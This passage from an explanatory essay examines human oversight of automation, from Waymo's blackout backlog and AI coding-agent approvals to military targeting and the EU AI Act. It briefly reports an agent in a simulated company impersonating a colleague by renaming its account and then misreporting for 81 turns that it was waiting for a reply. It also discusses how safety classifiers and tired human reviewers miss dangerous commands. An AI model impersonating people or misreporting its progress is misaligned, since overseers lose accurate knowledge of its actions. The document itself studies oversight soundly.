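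Not all of these stops happened at dark signals, and some may have been due to ordinary congestion or other drivers. Waymo did not publish how long each stop lasted, so the figures don't show how much of the delay came from waiting for an assistant. But the company agrees on the basic cause. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that in some cases delayed answers and added to the congestion.

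An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a request takes 30 seconds to answer and each car normally asks once an hour. The basic formula then allows 121 cars per assistant, so 43 is well within the limit. If a power cut makes each car ask after every 5 minutes of driving, the limit falls to 11. An assistant with 43 cars would need 21.5 minutes to answer each of them once, so a car would drive for 5 minutes, wait about 16 minutes for its turn and spend half a minute getting an answer.

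A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have had to free the cars in a particular order. Assistants who handle one car's request at a time cannot easily do that.

Emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the telephone. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Compared with these delays, some of the concern about communication lag seems secondary. The senator's report criticizes Waymo for a one-way delay of 250 milliseconds to its overseas assistants. That lag matters when it leaves an assistant with an outdated view of a moving scene, but it adds little to the delay when a stopped car waits ten minutes for an answer.

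Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who helped write the revised formula, called for regulation of remote assistance.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and with that context the cars ask for confirmation less often. Staff also receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the formula, marking blackouts lengthens the time a car can be left alone. It also removes a human check that Waymo had added as a precaution, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge dark intersections well enough on their own.

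A human check also doesn't guarantee a good decision. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a case in which an assistant gave a Waymo incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The companies had all told the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

### Supervising an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that can take actions with software tools, such as running programs, editing files and sending messages. Its user has the same three jobs as other supervisors:

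| Job | Airline pilot | User of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Enters a route | Writes instructions and sets which actions need approval |
| Monitoring | Checks the modes and the flight path | Reads a record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results |
| Intervening | Selects another mode or flies by hand | Rejects a proposed step, or stops the agent and corrects it |

An AI agent that asks for approval waits for the answer, unlike an aircraft, which keeps moving while the pilot thinks. The time pressure then comes mainly from the user's wish to get the work done. If the user has allowed the agent to act without asking, it may have finished a harmful action before anyone reads about it.

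Monitoring an agent can mean reading a long record in which few events matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the 201 recorded events, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

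The same study examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but usually no agent acted on it. A person who reads only the last few steps would therefore often be reading far from where the error occurred.

However, the AI model that labeled the records knew that every run had failed, which made the evidence easier to find. The study does not show how many human readers would have noticed the evidence at the time, or how often similar warnings appear in successful runs.

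### What users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, in ordinary use. At the time, the agent's default was to ask for approval of each action. New users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

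Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but users who approve each step can reject a bad one without interrupting. Interruptions would therefore probably rise once users stopped approving each step, even if they watched no more closely. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32 percent). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). The figures don't measure how many harmful actions people missed.

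People can get into the habit of approving requests without paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97 percent of requests to take an action. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. A better test is to include a request that people should refuse and see whether they do.

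Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were in a study, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. An automated classifier, a model that decides whether each action is safe, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 percent), so the human check added less than one percentage point to the classifier's result.

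Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the detection rate started much lower than in the clock tests, where people knew what they were looking for. The testers had a coding task to finish and no warning that a dangerous command might appear, which is closer to how people use an agent.

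The test may still exaggerate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making the classifier the default. But careful reviewers would have to do several times better than these testers to match the classifier.

Data from real use show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users had chosen which mode to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

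### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must pursue a goal while judging whether each step the agent takes toward it is safe. The agent produces more than they can read, so they start to approve steps without much thought. Doing less of the work also weakens the skill they need to catch a rare and serious mistake, as Bainbridge had argued about plant operators.

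Developers often train AI models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, this training could reward agents for writing confident, simplified summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

The evidence for each part of the argument comes from different places:

| Claim | Evidence that Mitchell and colleagues offer | Direct evidence from agents? |
|---|---|---|
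| Users stop reading what they approve | Reports by developers and users of coding agents | Yes |
| Users rely on shortcuts | Experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests | Yes |
| Long use weakens skill and judgment | Research on older automation and on other AI tools, including brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot | Very little |
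| Careless approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | Findings that people prefer chatbots that agree with them | No, this is a prediction |

Anthropic's experiment strengthens the first claim, because testers missed more as approvals accumulated. But people can recover from fatigue within a session, as Mackworth's participants did after a half-hour break, so showing a lasting loss of skill would require following people for months. Researchers could compare programmers who mainly supervise agents with similar programmers who still write most of their own code, testing how well each group finds faults without help.

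Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize as a long plan unfolds. This difference is a good reason not to assume that people will adapt, but it doesn't show that they can't. Anthropic's experienced users had changed how they supervised, though they may not have become better at it.

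Several of their remedies are practical:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Employers plant known errors to find out whether reviewers catch them, and arrange a break or retraining for those who don't.
- People take regular breaks, switch between tasks and do some of the work without AI.
- Someone other than the person who benefits from the result reviews the most important actions.

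Anthropic's swapped command was in effect a planted error, so the second remedy is feasible and can produce a useful figure. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge staff. Other remedies add work for the user. A question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" may improve one important decision, but a user asked it 50 times a day will probably stop thinking about the question too.

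### Fewer, better-chosen checks

People review much better when they are asked less often and about something that needs their judgment, which is the best argument against asking them to review more. Claude Code users rejected only 3 percent of the agent's requests to take an individual action, but 39 percent of the plans it presented before starting work. A plan shows everything the agent proposes to do, and the user knows best whether that is what they wanted. However, users may reject plans because of style or a missing feature, so the 39 percent is better evidence that they engage with plans than that they catch danger.

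Limited review time is another reason to require fewer checks. A person with 30 minutes a day to review 300 requests has 6 seconds for each, which is barely enough to read a command. If there are only 15 requests, the person has 2 minutes for each and can find out what the command would change.

In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, just under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as learning where the AI tended to go wrong and concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops recorded how participants felt about these approaches but did not establish which caught the most errors.

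Choosing the checks well is the hard part, because a person or a system has to decide which actions a human never sees. In Anthropic's experiment, 110 dangerous commands got past both the classifier and the tester. Apollo Research, a safety company, separately attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier still missed 7 percent of them after improvements. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so this figure does not estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

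*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting the number of checks to the reviewer's workload, a form of adaptive automation. Its example is a submarine crew member who handles computer security alerts alongside other duties. The system would estimate how busy the crew member is from the submarine's data, such as its depth, recent maneuvers and the number of nearby vessels. It would hold back minor alerts when workload is high and send more alerts for review when the submarine's communications are open to attack.

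Nobody has tested whether those data predict how well people review alerts. Conklin and colleagues also recognize that people may come to trust whatever the system handles alone, so their design records every hidden alert and regularly sends a sample to a person. This takes into account both the case for fewer checks and Mitchell and colleagues' concern about skill. Reviewers would see a manageable number of cases, including some that the computer had not classified as suspicious.

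### Approving military targets

Military targeting raises the same question with lives at stake. The number of strikes a force carries out per day, which people often use to discuss the issue, doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision. If a force strikes 600 targets in 24 hours and one officer approves them all, that officer has an average of at most 144 seconds per target. If 30 officers are on duty at all times and divide the targets equally, each target can have an average of up to 72 minutes of one officer's time.

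Decisions in the second case may still be rushed, because targets can arrive in bursts, officers may have other duties, and a moving target may leave only a minute to decide. Judging the review requires knowing how many people took part, how long each had, what information they saw and how often they said no.

In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. That limit applied to every shot, however few there were in an hour. If two drones were about to fire at once, an operator who divided the time equally had 15 seconds for each.

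### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that this oversight is meant to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove.

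The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behavior and interpret its output correctly. They must remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Oversight measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The Act became law in 2024, and most of its high-risk rules, including Article 14, were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Systems built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws had until August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so the original deadlines may not hold. The Act doesn't cover AI used only for military purposes, and an ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

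Article 14 does not set a minimum time for a decision, a maximum workload or a limit on how many systems one person may oversee. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't "effective" if the reviewer has no time to think, but the article gives no figure or method for deciding whether the time is too short. The US nuclear guidance on operator actions, by contrast, requires comparing the time needed with the time available.

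Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that oversight rules in general pay little attention to whether people can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. Gaube and colleagues include available time among the conditions for effective oversight, and propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. AI that grades students can count as high-risk under the Act. A university that gave reviewers the same 15 seconds per answer as participants had in the grading workshops would not break any time limit in Article 14, but it would have trouble showing that the review caught many mistakes.
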